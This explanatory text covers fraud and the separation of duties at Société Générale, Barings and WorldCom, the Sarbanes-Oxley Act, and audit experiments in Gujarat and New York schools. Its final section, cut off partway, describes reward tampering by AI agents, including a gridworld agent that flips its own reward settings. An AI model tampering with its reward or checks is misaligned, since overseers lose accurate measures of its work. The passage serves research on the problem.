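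On 8 January 2008 an employee asked Kerviel about eight trades that had produced an implausibly large risk figure. She later admitted she had not understood his answer. He cancelled the trades, the figure returned to normal, and her department closed the matter. A week later, staff who calculated how much capital the bank had to hold found the same eight trades and kept asking about them. Kerviel changed his story about who the other party was. The bank finally caught him when it took the missing step of contacting that party directly and learned that the trades did not exist.

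Société Générale had divided the duties, so it had people who could see the discrepancies, but they relied on the trader for the evidence that would resolve them. He also knew what they would check and when. The bank had no check on cancelled trades, which his method depended on. It also had too few people to do the checking. *Reports highlight SG weaknesses* describes a review by PricewaterhouseCoopers, which found that the bank's control staff had not kept pace with its trading.

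The inspectors worked for the bank they were judging, and this matters most for their finding that Kerviel's superiors did not know about his fraud. Kerviel has always said they knew. French courts convicted him, but in 2016 an appeal court cut the damages he owed from €4.9 billion to €1 million because the bank's own failings had contributed to the loss.

### The rules for dividing duties

Accountants call duties *incompatible* if different people should hold them. Control AC-5 in SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls, requires an organisation to identify these duties and then set permissions on its computers to keep them separate. At Société Générale, only assistants were supposed to enter provisions, but the bank's software did not enforce the rule. NIST adds that the people who administer access to a system should not also administer its audit records.

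Under *dual approval*, a transaction goes through only if two authorised people agree to it. This can stop a bad payment before it leaves the bank, whereas a reconciliation finds it afterwards. Dual approval gives little protection if the second person approves requests without checking them, as Barings' London office did with Leeson's requests for cash.

*Rotation* moves people between jobs so that a successor sees their books. Compulsory holidays have a similar effect, because a fraud like Kerviel's needs daily attention. Kerviel was reluctant to take leave, and his manager's superior raised this four times but accepted his excuses. In 1996 the US Federal Reserve advised banks to keep staff in sensitive positions away from their desks for at least two consecutive weeks a year. Rotation also has a drawback. A person who moves from checking trades to making them, as Kerviel did, knows how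 the checks work. A bank can reduce that advantage by varying what it checks and when.

When an office is too small to divide the work, GAO requires a substitute, which accountants call a *compensating control*. Barings' auditors faced this problem in Singapore. Staff in London could have compensated without hiring anyone there by using the exchange's margin formula to calculate how much cash Leeson's reported positions required. *Not Just One Man* points out that they would have found he was asking for far too much.

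### The Clark-Wilson model

David Clark, a computer scientist, and David Wilson, who worked at an accounting firm, turned these bookkeeping rules into a design for computer systems in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987). They argued that businesses cared more about preventing improper changes to their records than about keeping secrets, which had been the focus of military security.

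The first step in their model is to mark the data that needs protection, such as the balances in a ledger. People can change this data only by running a *transformation procedure*, a program that a responsible person has certified. If the data is valid before the program runs, it must still be valid afterwards. For example, a payments program might always debit one account and credit another by the same amount. When a user enters new data, the program must either convert it into a valid entry or reject it. Separate verification procedures test whether the protected data is valid, for instance by checking that the books balance.

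Next, the system ties each user to particular procedures and data. It stores a list of permitted combinations:

(user, procedure, data)

One entry in the access list might let a trader run the program that enters trades in the Nikkei ledger, and another might let a settlement clerk run the program that confirms them. The system verifies the user's identity and refuses any combination of user, program and ledger that is not on the list. Someone must also certify that the list separates incompatible duties, so that no user can both enter and confirm a trade. Every program records its actions in a log that users can add to but not erase.

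Finally, a person who certifies a procedure or decides who may use it may not run it. Without this rule, one person could approve a program for rewriting prices, add themselves to the list of permitted users and then run it.

In such a system, Leeson's staff would have needed a certified procedure for correcting prices to replace 17,810 with 18,815, and the log would have kept the original figure. Kerviel's trades would be harder to stop because they were properly formed entries, and no program can tell from an entry's form whether another bank agreed to it. Clark and Wilson relied on the division of duties to keep the records consistent with the outside world. That works only if the person who confirms a trade gets the evidence from a source other than the trader.

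### When the people who should check each other cooperate

AC-5 is meant to reduce the risk of abuse that doesn't involve collusion. If the trader and the clerk agree to deceive the bank, they hold both duties between them.

Société Générale's inspectors suspected this had happened. An assistant in the operations division, whose job included the first check on Kerviel, had entered almost 15% of the false trades. The subject line of an email he sent Kerviel on 31 December 2007 contained the figure €1,464,129,513, which was within 2% of the hidden profit the inspectors later calculated. The bank could not question the assistant during the criminal investigation and left the matter to the courts. Kerviel was the only defendant at the trial. The assistant might have entered the false trades only because he trusted Kerviel, but the email is harder to explain that way.

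The economist Jean Tirole analysed the problem in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986). His model has a principal, an agent, and a supervisor who reports on the agent's work. The supervisor sometimes obtains proof of something the agent would prefer to hide, and can suppress the proof but not forge it. The agent will offer money or favours for the supervisor's silence, worth up to what the agent would lose if exposed.

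Suppose a trader would lose a bonus of 100 if exposed, and the bank pays the supervisor 20 for reporting him. Any bribe between 20 and 100 leaves both of them better off than if the supervisor reports. The bank can remove the temptation by raising the reward to 100 or cutting the bonus to 20. Both options are costly, because a supervisor whose pay depends heavily on what they find will want compensation for the risk, and a trader with a smaller bonus has less reason to work. Fear of prison narrows the range of bribes both would accept, but a supervisor who is friends with the trader can stay silent without a bribe.

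The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners surveys its members about frauds they have investigated. Its 2024 report covered 1,921 cases. The median loss was $75,000 when one person acted alone, $135,000 with two people and $329,000 with three or more. Collusion probably explains part of the difference, because people who collude can get around checks that would have stopped a fraud early. But large frauds may also need more people, and the survey covers only discovered frauds.

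Clark and Wilson suggested choosing at random who performs each check, so that a wrongdoer cannot know whom to recruit. If one clerk in ten is corrupt, a false trade has a one in ten chance of reaching that clerk. The chance that three in a row all do is one in a thousand, and Kerviel needed hundreds of false trades to pass. This calculation assumes that the other nine clerks would each object. That assumption fails if an executive can give all ten the same order, as happened at WorldCom, or if the checkers are copies of one AI model and miss the same errors.

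## WorldCom and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

The American telephone company WorldCom divided its accounting among several groups in different cities, but they all took instructions from the office of the chief financial officer, Scott Sullivan. On 25 June 2002 the company announced that it had wrongly excluded $3.852 billion of expenses when calculating its profits. It filed for bankruptcy less than a month later. In *Report of Investigation*, Beresford, Katzenbach and Rogers (2003), three directors who joined the board after the announcement, counted more than $9 billion of false or unsupported entries between 1999 and early 2002. They could not interview Sullivan, the chief executive Bernard Ebbers, or anyone from the outside auditor, Arthur Andersen.

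### Running costs recorded as assets

WorldCom paid other telephone companies to carry its customers' calls. These *line costs* made up about half of its expenses, and analysts watched them closely as a share of revenue. When the telephone business declined in 2000, line costs rose to about 50% of revenue or more, but WorldCom kept reporting 42%. Ebbers had a personal reason to keep the share price up, because he had borrowed heavily against his WorldCom shares. The board eventually gave him more than $400 million in loans and guarantees so that he would not have to sell the shares.

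Sullivan's staff first lowered reported expenses by releasing accruals, money WorldCom had set aside for bills it expected from other telephone companies. WorldCom could properly release a surplus if the bills came in lower than expected, but in 1999 and 2000 staff released about $3.3 billion, often without checking whether there was any surplus. According to the SEC's complaint against two of the accountants (2002), senior managers stopped because they thought the auditors might notice further releases.

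They then began to record line costs as assets, which is called *capitalising* them. Suppose a company pays 100 to rent telephone lines for a year. The rent is an operating expense and reduces that year's profit by 100. If the company instead buys a cable for 100 that will last ten years, it records an asset and charges 10 against profit each year. Recording the rent as if it were a cable therefore raises the first year's profit by 90.

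WorldCom capitalised about $3.5 billion of line costs over five quarters. In three of them, this turned a loss into a profit:

| $ million | Line costs recorded as assets | Profit before tax, as reported | Without those entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| April to June 2001 | 560 | 159 | −401 |
| October to December 2001 | 841 | 401 | −440 |
| January to March 2002 | 818 | 240 | −578 |

Unlike an estimate of bad debts, these entries did not depend on a forecast. The controller, David Myers, and the director of general accounting, Buford Yates, had considered the same idea in July 2000 and found no support for it in the accounting rules. Beresford and colleagues found only Sullivan willing to defend it.

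### Orders from above

WorldCom had a control that should have stopped these entries. Ordinary capital spending needed an Authorization for Expenditure, and the line costs had none. Accountants at headquarters entered them in the ledger after the quarter ended. In April 2001 a manager booked the first entry, for $771 million, from a one-page list of amounts and account numbers. This did not worry her, because she often booked entries of more than $500 million without detailed support. Later that year Myers gave the director of another group a Post-it note with the amount to add to capital spending.

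The company also had separate records that could have exposed the entries. One group listed everything WorldCom owned, another tracked what it spent on equipment, and the two compared their figures. Each quarter they found hundreds of millions of dollars in assets that nobody had bought, and they made the records agree by adding the false amounts to their own. In August 2001, shortly before Andersen planned to examine the account that held the first $544 million, the head of property accounting moved that sum into ten invented fibre-optic assets of exactly $54.4 million each, which his staff labelled with Sullivan's initials.

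Some employees refused to take part. A manager in the group that tracked spending would not spread the false amounts across the company's businesses, so his superior did it. The superior kept taking part, partly because he feared that losing his job would endanger his immigration status. By early 2002 nobody in property accounting would book the entry, and after two weeks Betty Vinson, an accountant at headquarters, booked it.

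This was override because executives could ignore the approval procedure and replace anyone who objected, even though the procedure and the separate groups still existed. Override differs from the collusion that Tirole modelled because the executive does not have to share the gains with the clerk and may need only the threat of dismissal. Sullivan did give several finance managers and their spouses $20,000 per couple from his own money in late 2000, but the recipients told the investigators that he had asked for nothing in return.

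Executives also controlled who could see the ledger. When Myers learned in July 2001 that internal auditors were reviewing line costs, he had the employee in charge of the system's security block their access to the area that held the corporate adjustments. Andersen asked for access to the ledger several times, and WorldCom refused, but Andersen apparently never told the board's audit committee. Andersen was also reassured by how little WorldCom's figures varied, when a ratio that stayed at 42% quarter after quarter in a collapsing market should have made it suspicious.

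Beresford and colleagues had no direct evidence that Ebbers knew about the capitalised costs, though Sullivan said he did. Sullivan later pleaded guilty and testified against Ebbers, whom a jury convicted of fraud in 2005.

### How internal auditors found the entries

Cynthia Cooper, who ran WorldCom's internal audit department, answered to Sullivan for most purposes. Until 2002 her department mainly examined operations and left the accounts to Andersen. In late 2001 one of her managers noticed that a chart listed $2.3 billion of capital spending under "Corporate" and asked what the projects were. The investigators could not find out what answer he got. The final version of the chart left out most of the money, and a footnote mentioned line costs among the excluded items.

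Cooper's team returned to capital spending in May 2002. A finance director attributed a discrepancy to "prepaid capacity", a term he said he did not understand. Gene Morse, one of Cooper's managers, then gained access to the journal entry system and quickly found the transfers, because they were very large round numbers. An operations director who received full access that spring found them within minutes. WorldCom's executives had kept the entries secret mainly by limiting access, since the entries were easy to recognise.

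Sullivan asked Cooper to delay the audit until later in the year, after a planned restructuring in which he hoped to write off the false assets. Instead, on about 12 June, she and a colleague took the matter to Max Bobbitt, chair of the audit committee, according to WorldCom's *Sworn Statement Pursuant to Section 21(a)(1)*. Five days later they asked Vinson, then Yates, then Myers for documents supporting the entries. Myers admitted he had none and said he would not create any. The board fired Sullivan on 25 June.

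Cooper had some protection, because the audit committee had to review any decision by management to dismiss the head of internal audit. Her timing also helped. Ebbers had resigned in April, and the accounting firm KPMG, which had replaced Andersen in May, had no earlier approval of the accounts to defend.

### What the 2002 Act changed

Congress had been debating accounting reform since Enron's collapse, and WorldCom's announcement sped up the reform. President Bush signed *Public Law 107–204* (2002), the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, on 30 July.

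Section 301 makes the audit committee responsible for hiring, paying and overseeing the outside auditor, and for settling the auditor's disagreements with management. Its members must be independent directors who take no other fees from the company. The committee must also give employees a confidential, anonymous way to report doubts about the accounts. WorldCom's accountants had complained to one another partly because they knew of no independent person to tell.

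Under section 302, the chief executive and chief financial officer must certify each quarterly and annual report. They must state that they know of nothing untrue in it, that they are responsible for the company's internal controls, and that they have told the auditors and the audit committee of any fraud by people with a significant role in those controls. This makes it harder for a chief executive to blame subordinates. If misconduct later forces the company to correct its accounts, section 304 requires both officers to repay bonuses and share-sale profits from the twelve months after the false report.

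Section 404(a) requires management to assess the company's controls over financial reporting each year and publish its conclusion. Section 404(b) requires the outside auditor to examine the controls and give its own opinion. Under 404(a) alone, the only required assessment would come from the managers the controls are supposed to restrain.

Section 201 stops auditors from selling bookkeeping, valuations, accounting system design and certain other services to the companies they audit. Otherwise, an auditor that designed a client's ledger would be checking its own work. The client's audit committee must approve permitted services, such as tax advice, in advance.

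Finally, the Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect and discipline the auditors of listed companies. The SEC approves the board's rules and budget and can remove its members for misconduct. Listed companies fund the board through a compulsory fee based on their market value, so no company can cut off its funding over an unwelcome inspection. In November 2026, the SEC gave final approval to the board's standard for audit firms' quality control (Bramwell, 2026, *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'*).

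The Act therefore took control of the outside auditor's appointment and pay away from the executives whose figures the auditor checks. It left the finance chief reporting to the chief executive, and it did not require companies to have an internal audit department. The New York Stock Exchange does require one, but *IIA urges SEC to reject NYSE audit proposal* (Cohn, 2026) describes a plan to give newly listed companies up to five years to set it up. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) opposes the plan.

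### COSO and material weaknesses

Managers need criteria for deciding whether their controls work. Most American companies use a framework from the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations, or COSO, a group of five accounting and finance associations. It published the framework in 1992 and revised it in 2013. GAO's standards for federal agencies use the same five components, and WorldCom had problems with each:

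| Component | What it covers | At WorldCom |
|---|---|---|
| Control environment | How leaders behave and who answers to whom | Ebbers reportedly called a code of conduct a "colossal waste of time" |
| Risk assessment | Working out where the accounts could go wrong | The audit committee met for three to five hours a year, though WorldCom had never integrated the many companies it had bought |
| Control activities | Approvals, reconciliations and the division of duties | Accountants booked assets without the usual spending approval |
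| Information and communication | Getting accurate information to the people who need it | Managers altered revenue reports before giving them to Andersen |
| Monitoring activities | Checking that the other controls work | WorldCom had about half as many internal auditors per employee as its competitors |

A *material weakness* is a flaw in a company's controls that leaves a reasonable possibility that the company will not prevent or catch a material misstatement in time. A misstatement is material if it is large enough to matter to investors. If one accountant can book $500 million without documents or a second approval, the company has a material weakness even if every entry so far has been correct. A company with even one material weakness must report that its controls are ineffective.

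### Evidence on weak controls

The new disclosures let researchers compare companies with strong and weak controls. Jeffrey Doyle, Weili Ge and Sarah McVay (2007) studied 705 companies that had disclosed at least one material weakness between August 2002 and November 2005. They measured how closely each company's accruals matched the cash it received or paid in the previous, current and following years. Accruals generally matched cash less closely at companies with weaknesses. The link came from company-wide weaknesses, such as an ineffective finance department. Weaknesses confined to one account showed no such link, perhaps because an auditor who knows about a faulty inventory system can count the inventory.

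Hollis Ashbaugh-Skaife and colleagues (2008) found that companies with weak controls had unusually large accruals in both directions. This suggests that many of the errors were honest mistakes, since most would have been upward if managers had mainly used the weaknesses to inflate profit. The researchers also followed companies over time and found that when an auditor confirmed that a company had fixed its weaknesses, its accruals became more accurate than those of companies that had not fixed theirs.

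That comparison over time is stronger evidence than a comparison at a single point in time, because companies with weak controls also tend to be smaller, faster-growing and harder to account for. But it does not fully isolate the effect of the controls, because a company that fixes them has often also hired a better finance chief. Auditors may also have discovered some weaknesses because they had already found errors in the accounts, which would link the two even if the weaknesses had not caused the errors.

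Peter Iliev (2010) made a cleaner comparison, between companies just above and just below the size at which section 404 took effect. From late 2004, it applied to American companies whose publicly traded shares were worth at least $75 million, while smaller ones could wait. Companies close to the threshold should otherwise be similar. Some might have kept their value down to avoid the rule, so Iliev used their values from 2002, before anyone knew the threshold. Compliance led companies to report profits more conservatively, but it roughly doubled their audit fees and on balance reduced their market value. These were small companies in the first years of the rule, when compliance cost the most, so the result doesn't show that section 404's costs exceeded its benefits for large ones.

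In 2010 Congress permanently exempted companies below the $75 million line from the auditor's opinion under 404(b), though they still had to assess their own controls. Ge, Koester and McVay (2017) estimated that exempt companies saved $388 million in audit fees between 2007 and 2014, and that those which wrongly reported effective controls lost $719 million in earnings because they did not fix the problems. The second estimate depends on a statistical model of which companies had hidden weaknesses, since nobody had audited their controls.

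The exemption may soon become much wider. In May 2026 the SEC proposed changes that would exempt about 81% of the domestic companies it analysed from needing an auditor's opinion on their controls, according to the law professor Georgiev (2026). *SEC audit rule rollback puts $400m in accounting fees at risk* (Umesh, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that audit firms are lobbying to protect those fees. The firms' financial interest makes them unreliable judges of the rule's value, but the independent research on smaller companies partly supports their case.

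### From accruals to real business decisions

Managers who find accruals harder to manipulate can turn to real-activities manipulation. They can cut research or advertising, as most executives in Graham's survey said their companies would, or make more goods than they can sell.

Suppose a factory has fixed costs of 1,000 a year and spends 5 on materials and labour for each unit. It sells 100 units at 20 each. If it makes 100 units, each carries 10 of the fixed costs and costs 15 in total, so profit is 500. If it makes 200, each carries 5 of the fixed costs and costs 10 in total, so profit rises to 1,000. The 100 unsold units go into a warehouse and are recorded as an asset worth 1,000. The accounts follow the rules, but the factory's net cash for the year has fallen from 500 to zero, and it may never sell the extra goods.

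Sugata Roychowdhury (2006) developed three measures to detect such decisions. They compare a company's operating cash flow, production costs and discretionary spending with what is normal for its industry and year, given its sales. For discretionary spending, which includes research, advertising and administration, the normal level is

DISEXP / A = α₀ + α₁(1/A) + β(S/A)

where *DISEXP* is this year's spending, *A* is the company's assets at the start of the year and *S* is the previous year's sales. The researcher estimates the coefficients from other companies in the same industry, and spending well below the predicted level suggests that managers cut it to raise profit. Production costs include any increase in inventory, so in the factory example they rise from 1,500 to 2,000 although sales have not changed.

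Roychowdhury applied these measures to companies that had just avoided a loss between 1987 and 2001, with profits below 0.5% of assets. Their production costs were higher than normal by about 5% of assets, and their discretionary spending was lower by about 6%. Managers therefore seem to have used such methods before the Act. But these measures, like the accrual models, cannot identify motives, and some of the companies may have cut advertising because a product had failed.

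Daniel Cohen, Aiyesha Dey and Thomas Lys (2008) used these measures to follow American companies from 1987 to 2005. Manipulation through accruals rose until the Act passed in 2002 and then fell, while real-activities manipulation fell before the Act and rose after it. After 2002, companies that only just reached an earnings target relied less on accruals and more on business decisions than similar companies had before.

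Suppose a manager needs 10 more units of profit and can get *a* from accruals and *k* from business decisions, at personal costs of c·a²/2 and k²/2. The total cost is lowest when the last unit from each source costs the same, so c·a = k. If *c* is 1, the manager takes 5 from each. If stricter auditing raises *c* to 4, the manager takes 2 from accruals and 8 from business decisions. Reported profit is the same, but more of it comes from decisions that damage the business.

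The total cost to the manager also rises, from 25 to 40. A manager who gains only 30 by reaching the target would now report the shortfall. Stricter auditing can therefore reduce total manipulation while increasing the share done through business decisions.

Amy Zang (2012) found evidence that managers make this trade-off. Companies whose earlier accruals left little room for more relied more on business decisions. Companies in a weak competitive or financial position, which would be hurt most by damage to the business, relied more on accruals. Managers can still adjust accruals after the year ends, and they used fewer accruals when their business decisions had raised profit more than expected.

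Zang's findings make it plausible that the Act caused the shift, but they do not prove it. Most of the Act applied to all listed companies at about the same time, so Cohen and his colleagues had no unaffected group for comparison. There was also a recession in those years, along with the Enron and WorldCom scandals and the collapse of Andersen, all of which could have made managers and auditors more cautious about accruals. Accrual manipulation had been unusually high just before the Act and might have fallen anyway. Section 404 cannot explain the first part of the change, because companies did not have to comply until late 2004. The Act probably contributed, but Cohen's study cannot separate its effect from that of the scandals that led to it. Comparing real-activities manipulation on either side of Iliev's $75 million line would be a better test of section 404.

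If the Act did cause the shift, the cost to shareholders could be considerable. An inflated accrual usually reverses the next year, whereas a cancelled research project may never restart. The auditor has nothing to correct in that case, because the accounts accurately show the lower research spending.

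## Two tests of independent checking: Gujarat's pollution auditors and New York's school examinations

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act left researchers few unaffected companies for comparison, but two later reforms applied to some factories or schools before others. In the Indian state of Gujarat, the pollution regulator let economists change the audit rules for about half the factories in two industrial regions. In New York City, about half the high schools sent examination papers elsewhere for marking a year before the rest did.

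### Factories that chose their auditors

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court ordered factories with a high potential for pollution to submit an audit every year. Each factory chose and paid its own audit firm. The firm visited three times a year, sampled the waste water and chimney gases, and sent the readings to the state's pollution board. The court had foreseen some of the dangers, so no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the board could strike off a firm that filed false reports.

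*Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that factories paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, although a proper one at a textile factory cost about 40,000. Many auditors were evidently skipping some samples. An audit firm that agreed the readings with a factory in advance could charge less than one that measured them, and factories preferred its reports.

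The researchers ran their experiment in 2009 and 2010 on 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. They picked about half at random for a new system and left the others under the old one.

Under the new system, a random draw decided which firm audited which factory, so a factory could not replace an auditor who reported high readings, and a firm could no longer win customers with a reputation for leniency. The auditor's fee was 45,000 rupees whatever the readings showed, enough to cover the sampling and leave a small profit. It came from a central pool of money raised for the study.

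Staff from independent engineering colleges then went back unannounced and repeated a random 20% of the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks. These *back-checks* are a form of reconciliation. The auditors knew the odds of a back-check but not where it would happen.

In the second year the researchers also paid for accuracy. They ranked the audit firms by how far their readings differed from the back-checks. The more accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

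### Readings just under the limit

Gujarat allowed up to 150 milligrams of suspended particles, such as soot and dust, per cubic metre of chimney gas. Under the old system, auditors reported 73% of factories as being between 75% and 100% of that limit and only 7% as being above it.

This bunching could have occurred without anyone lying. Factories might have cleaned their smoke just enough to comply, or the government might have set the limit at a level most factories could meet. Late in the second year, the researchers therefore also sent the colleges to some of the factories under the old system, without warning the auditors. The colleges found 19% of factories just under the limit and 59% above it. Researchers who study the gap in company profits at zero have no second measurement like this, which is one reason they still disagree about it.

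Under the old system, 29% of audit readings across all pollutants falsely showed a factory within its limit. The new system cut such false reports by about 80% but did not end them. Its auditors still put 39% of factories just under the particle limit, while the colleges found only 14% in that range.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution at the factories in the new one. The improvement therefore did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

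### What happened to the pollution

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at factories in both groups. Pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories in the new system. This difference is larger than it may sound, because readings varied enormously. For one common measure of water pollution, with a legal limit of 30 milligrams per litre, a standard deviation was about 200 milligrams per litre, so 0.21 standard deviations is about 42, which is more than the limit.

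Yet the auditors' own readings averaged 0.10 standard deviations higher in the new system than in the old. Anyone who compared only the audit reports would have concluded that the reform had worsened pollution. A manager could misjudge the salespeople in the first section's model in the same way once they no longer kept their own ledger.

Nearly all the improvement was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest factories. The share of readings within the legal limits barely rose. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the board enforced the limits. An accurate record gave a factory a reason to clean up only if the board was likely to act on it. When the board's own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the power more than 70% of the time. It did so less than 10% of the time for factories at up to one and a half times the limit.

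A few extremely dirty factories in the old system account for part of the difference. Capping the highest 1% of readings shrinks the fall to 0.11 standard deviations, but the researchers argue against capping because those factories had long records of violations. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the research network behind the experiment, reports a 28% reduction in air and water pollutants, but the paper's estimate for air alone is too small to distinguish from chance.

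### Which part of the new system worked

Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package because they had too few factories to test each one separately. But auditors in the new system reported higher readings from the first season, a year before anyone offered them a bonus for accuracy, so random assignment, the fixed fee and the back-checks must together have had some effect without the bonus.

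When the bonus began, reported pollution jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations under the new system, with no similar jump under the old one, which suggests that the bonus also helped. But the researchers had also shown each auditor how the bonus formula scored their first-year readings, and learning that someone had checked their work so closely might itself have changed what they reported.

The evidence for the back-checks is weaker. Once the colleges started visiting factories under the old system, audit firms that had recently been back-checked reported more accurately at those factories, though their pay did not depend on accuracy.

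The parts probably depend on one another. Without back-checks, an auditor could take the higher fee and still invent the readings, or accept a bribe after being assigned to a factory. If factories still chose their auditors, a lenient firm would keep winning business even if back-checks occasionally exposed it. A randomly assigned auditor whose fee did not cover the laboratory bill would still skip samples. The experiment lasted only two years, which may have been too short for auditors and back-checkers to start colluding.

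The higher fee added 21,000 rupees ($420) per audit, and most of that paid for sampling that auditors should have been doing already. The researchers put the total cost, including the back-checks and the factories' new pollution equipment, at about $1,300 per factory and the benefit at about $7,300. They call these numbers far from definitive.

Gujarat adopted much of the system in 2015. Software now assigns auditors at random, and 3ie's *Improved Gujarat's third-party environmental audit norms* lists a predetermined fee and expert rechecking among the changes. Factories pay the fee themselves but cannot choose the auditor or vary the amount.

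India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) has since issued national rules that are less clear. One rule requires random assignment, but another includes audits assigned by a project's owner in an auditor's duties, and a third leaves fees to later guidelines. Mongabay-India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) points out that the rules do not address the conflict of interest that payment can create. It also reports that 5,671 of the 11,562 posts at India's state pollution boards were vacant, so there may be nobody to act on even honest reports.

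### Too many pupils with exactly 65

Pupils in New York State must pass Regents examinations to graduate from high school. Scores run from 0 to 100, and for most of the 2000s a pupil needed 65 in each of five core subjects for a standard diploma, or 55 for a lesser one. Teachers at the pupil's own school marked the papers. In mathematics and science, they had to re-mark any paper that scored between 60 and 64.

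The second marking was meant to make the scores more accurate. But it applied to papers that had just failed and not to those that had just passed, so it could correct a mistake only in the pupil's favour. The second marker also knew that a few more points would probably change the result.

Dee, Dobbie and colleagues (2019), in *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, examined 1.6 million papers from New York City between 2004 and 2010. They fitted a smooth curve to the number of pupils at each score, leaving out the scores around the pass marks, and used the curve to predict how many pupils should have had those scores. The share of papers that teachers pushed over the mark is then

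½ × [(expected − actual, just below) + (actual − expected, at or just above)]

Suppose 1,000 pupils sit an examination, and the curve predicts 20 at each score from 60 to 65. The school reports 12 pupils at each score from 60 to 64, and 60 pupils at the pass mark of 65. The 40 pupils missing below the pass mark match the 40 extra at it, so teachers raised 4% of all the papers, and 40% of the 100 that should have narrowly failed.

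In the real data, teachers had raised the scores on about 6% of all core papers and 44% of those that would otherwise have fallen just short. The practice was common throughout the city. The share of these near-miss papers with raised scores was 24% at a school near the bottom of the range and 56% at one near the top.

Pupils could not have aimed for 65, because only the markers had the charts that converted raw marks into final scores. Honest correction of errors doesn't explain the surplus either, since it would have raised some pupils' scores well above the pass mark, and in mathematics and science almost all the surplus was at exactly 55 or 65. The city's younger pupils also sat tests with important pass marks, but the state marked those centrally, and their scores showed no gap.

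### Banning the second marking, then moving the papers

In February 2011 the Wall Street Journal published an investigation based on the researchers' analysis, according to Andrews (2016) in *Test-score inflation can boost graduation rates but comes with consequences*. That May, the state told schools to stop marking papers a second time. In June 2012, 164 of the city's schools joined a pilot in which teachers from other schools marked the papers at central sites, and by June 2013 every school had to do the same. The table gives the share of papers just below 65 that teachers raised:

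| June examinations | Where teachers marked | Pilot schools | Other schools |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010, second marking allowed | Own school | 73% | 62% |
| 2011, second marking banned | Own school | 17% | 13% |
| 2012, second marking banned | Pilot schools' papers at central sites | 0.4% | 12% |
| 2013, second marking banned | All papers at central sites | 0.6% | 1.4% |

The ban came first and was followed by the larger drop. But it also came three months after the newspaper report, and some teachers may have stopped because they knew anyone could now find the pattern in the scores. The table doesn't show how much of the drop was due to the ban and how much to the report.

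The evidence for central marking is clearer, because manipulation disappeared at the pilot schools while it hardly changed elsewhere. The city did not choose the pilot schools at random, but their pupils' earlier test scores were similar to those at other schools. Nobody observed central marking while second marking was still allowed, so it is unknown whether central marking would have been enough without the ban.

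The method also cannot detect a teacher who is slightly generous with every paper, because that generosity leaves no gap at 65. The 2013 figures therefore show that markers had stopped giving special treatment to pupils near the pass mark, but not that marking was unbiased.

### Teachers who were probably being kind

Dee and colleagues found little evidence that teachers were protecting themselves, even though the city graded its schools partly on these results. Teachers raised 60% of the near misses in 2001 and 2002, before the government began holding schools accountable for their scores, and 42% between 2008 and 2010. Schools that had received a D or an F from the city manipulated scores about as much as those with an A or a B. In an experiment that offered some schools up to $3,000 per staff member for better results, those schools manipulated scores slightly less than the others.

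The researchers conclude, largely by ruling out other explanations, that teachers wanted to spare pupils the consequences of narrowly failing. Cutting the link between pay and results would therefore have done little here.

The city could move the papers without accusing anyone of corruption. The new markers were also teachers, and probably just as sympathetic, but they were not marking their own pupils' papers. This also mattered for fairness, because teachers had helped some pupils more than others. Among pupils who had narrowly failed, teachers were less likely to help those with disciplinary records or many absences, and slightly less likely to help Black and Hispanic pupils than white and Asian ones.

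### Pupils helped and harmed

Dee and colleagues estimated the effect of a raised score by comparing pupils who scored around the pass mark with those who scored higher, before and after the reforms. A raised score increased a pupil's chance of graduating by about 17 percentage points. It also reduced the chance of taking the courses for an advanced diploma by about 10 points, apparently because pupils who should have failed algebra never had to go back and learn it. The second estimate is much less certain, and the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from roughly zero to 20 points.

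Of every 100 pupils whose scores teachers would once have raised to a pass, about 50 now retook the examination, passed and graduated with an ordinary diploma. Another 23 never passed, but would have missed graduation for some other reason even with a pass. About 17 did not get a diploma they would otherwise have received, and about 10 passed later and went on to the advanced courses.

Dee and colleagues do not estimate the financial cost of central marking. They calculate that manipulation had allowed about 1,000 more pupils to graduate each year, which honest marking ended. They had no data on the pupils' later jobs or earnings, so they could not tell how much the lost diplomas mattered. A state that wanted such pupils to graduate could lower the pass mark for everyone, whereas under the old system, whether a pupil with a score of 63 passed depended on which school marked the paper.

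## Reward tampering in theory and in the laboratory

The reforms in Gujarat and New York took records away from people who had reasons to make them look better. AI researchers have also studied a different approach, which leaves an agent able to alter its record but trains it in a way that gives it no incentive to do so. They began with agents in simple simulated worlds, several years before language models could edit their own tests.

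### Changing the reward function or deceiving it

A *reward function* is a rule, usually a computer program, that turns information about the world into a reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two ways to tamper with one. An agent can change the function or give it false information. Some versions of Super Mario contain a bug that lets a player run any code by making certain moves, and a capable agent could use it to rewrite its score. A self-driving car might instead find a bug in its GPS receiver that makes the car appear to have arrived, and stop driving. Leeson's fraud resembled the second kind of tampering, because Barings calculated his profits correctly from false prices.

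The paper's main example is an agent that pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid. Its reward at each step is

R = d × (diamonds in the goal area) + r × (rocks in the goal area)

The designers want diamonds and no rocks, so *d* should be +1 and *r* should be −1, but they have set them the wrong way round. A user on the grid corrects both settings if the agent passes by. The agent can also flip either setting by standing on a particular square. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent that plans well will set both to +1 and push everything into the goal area. With one diamond and two rocks there, it receives a reward of 3 per step, although the intended settings would give −1.

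Everitt and colleagues analyse such cases with a *causal influence diagram*, which joins the parts of a situation with arrows from causes to effects. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for the rewards it maximises, and circles for everything else. The grid has two routes from an action to a reward:

action → positions of the rocks and diamonds → reward

action → settings *d* and *r* → reward

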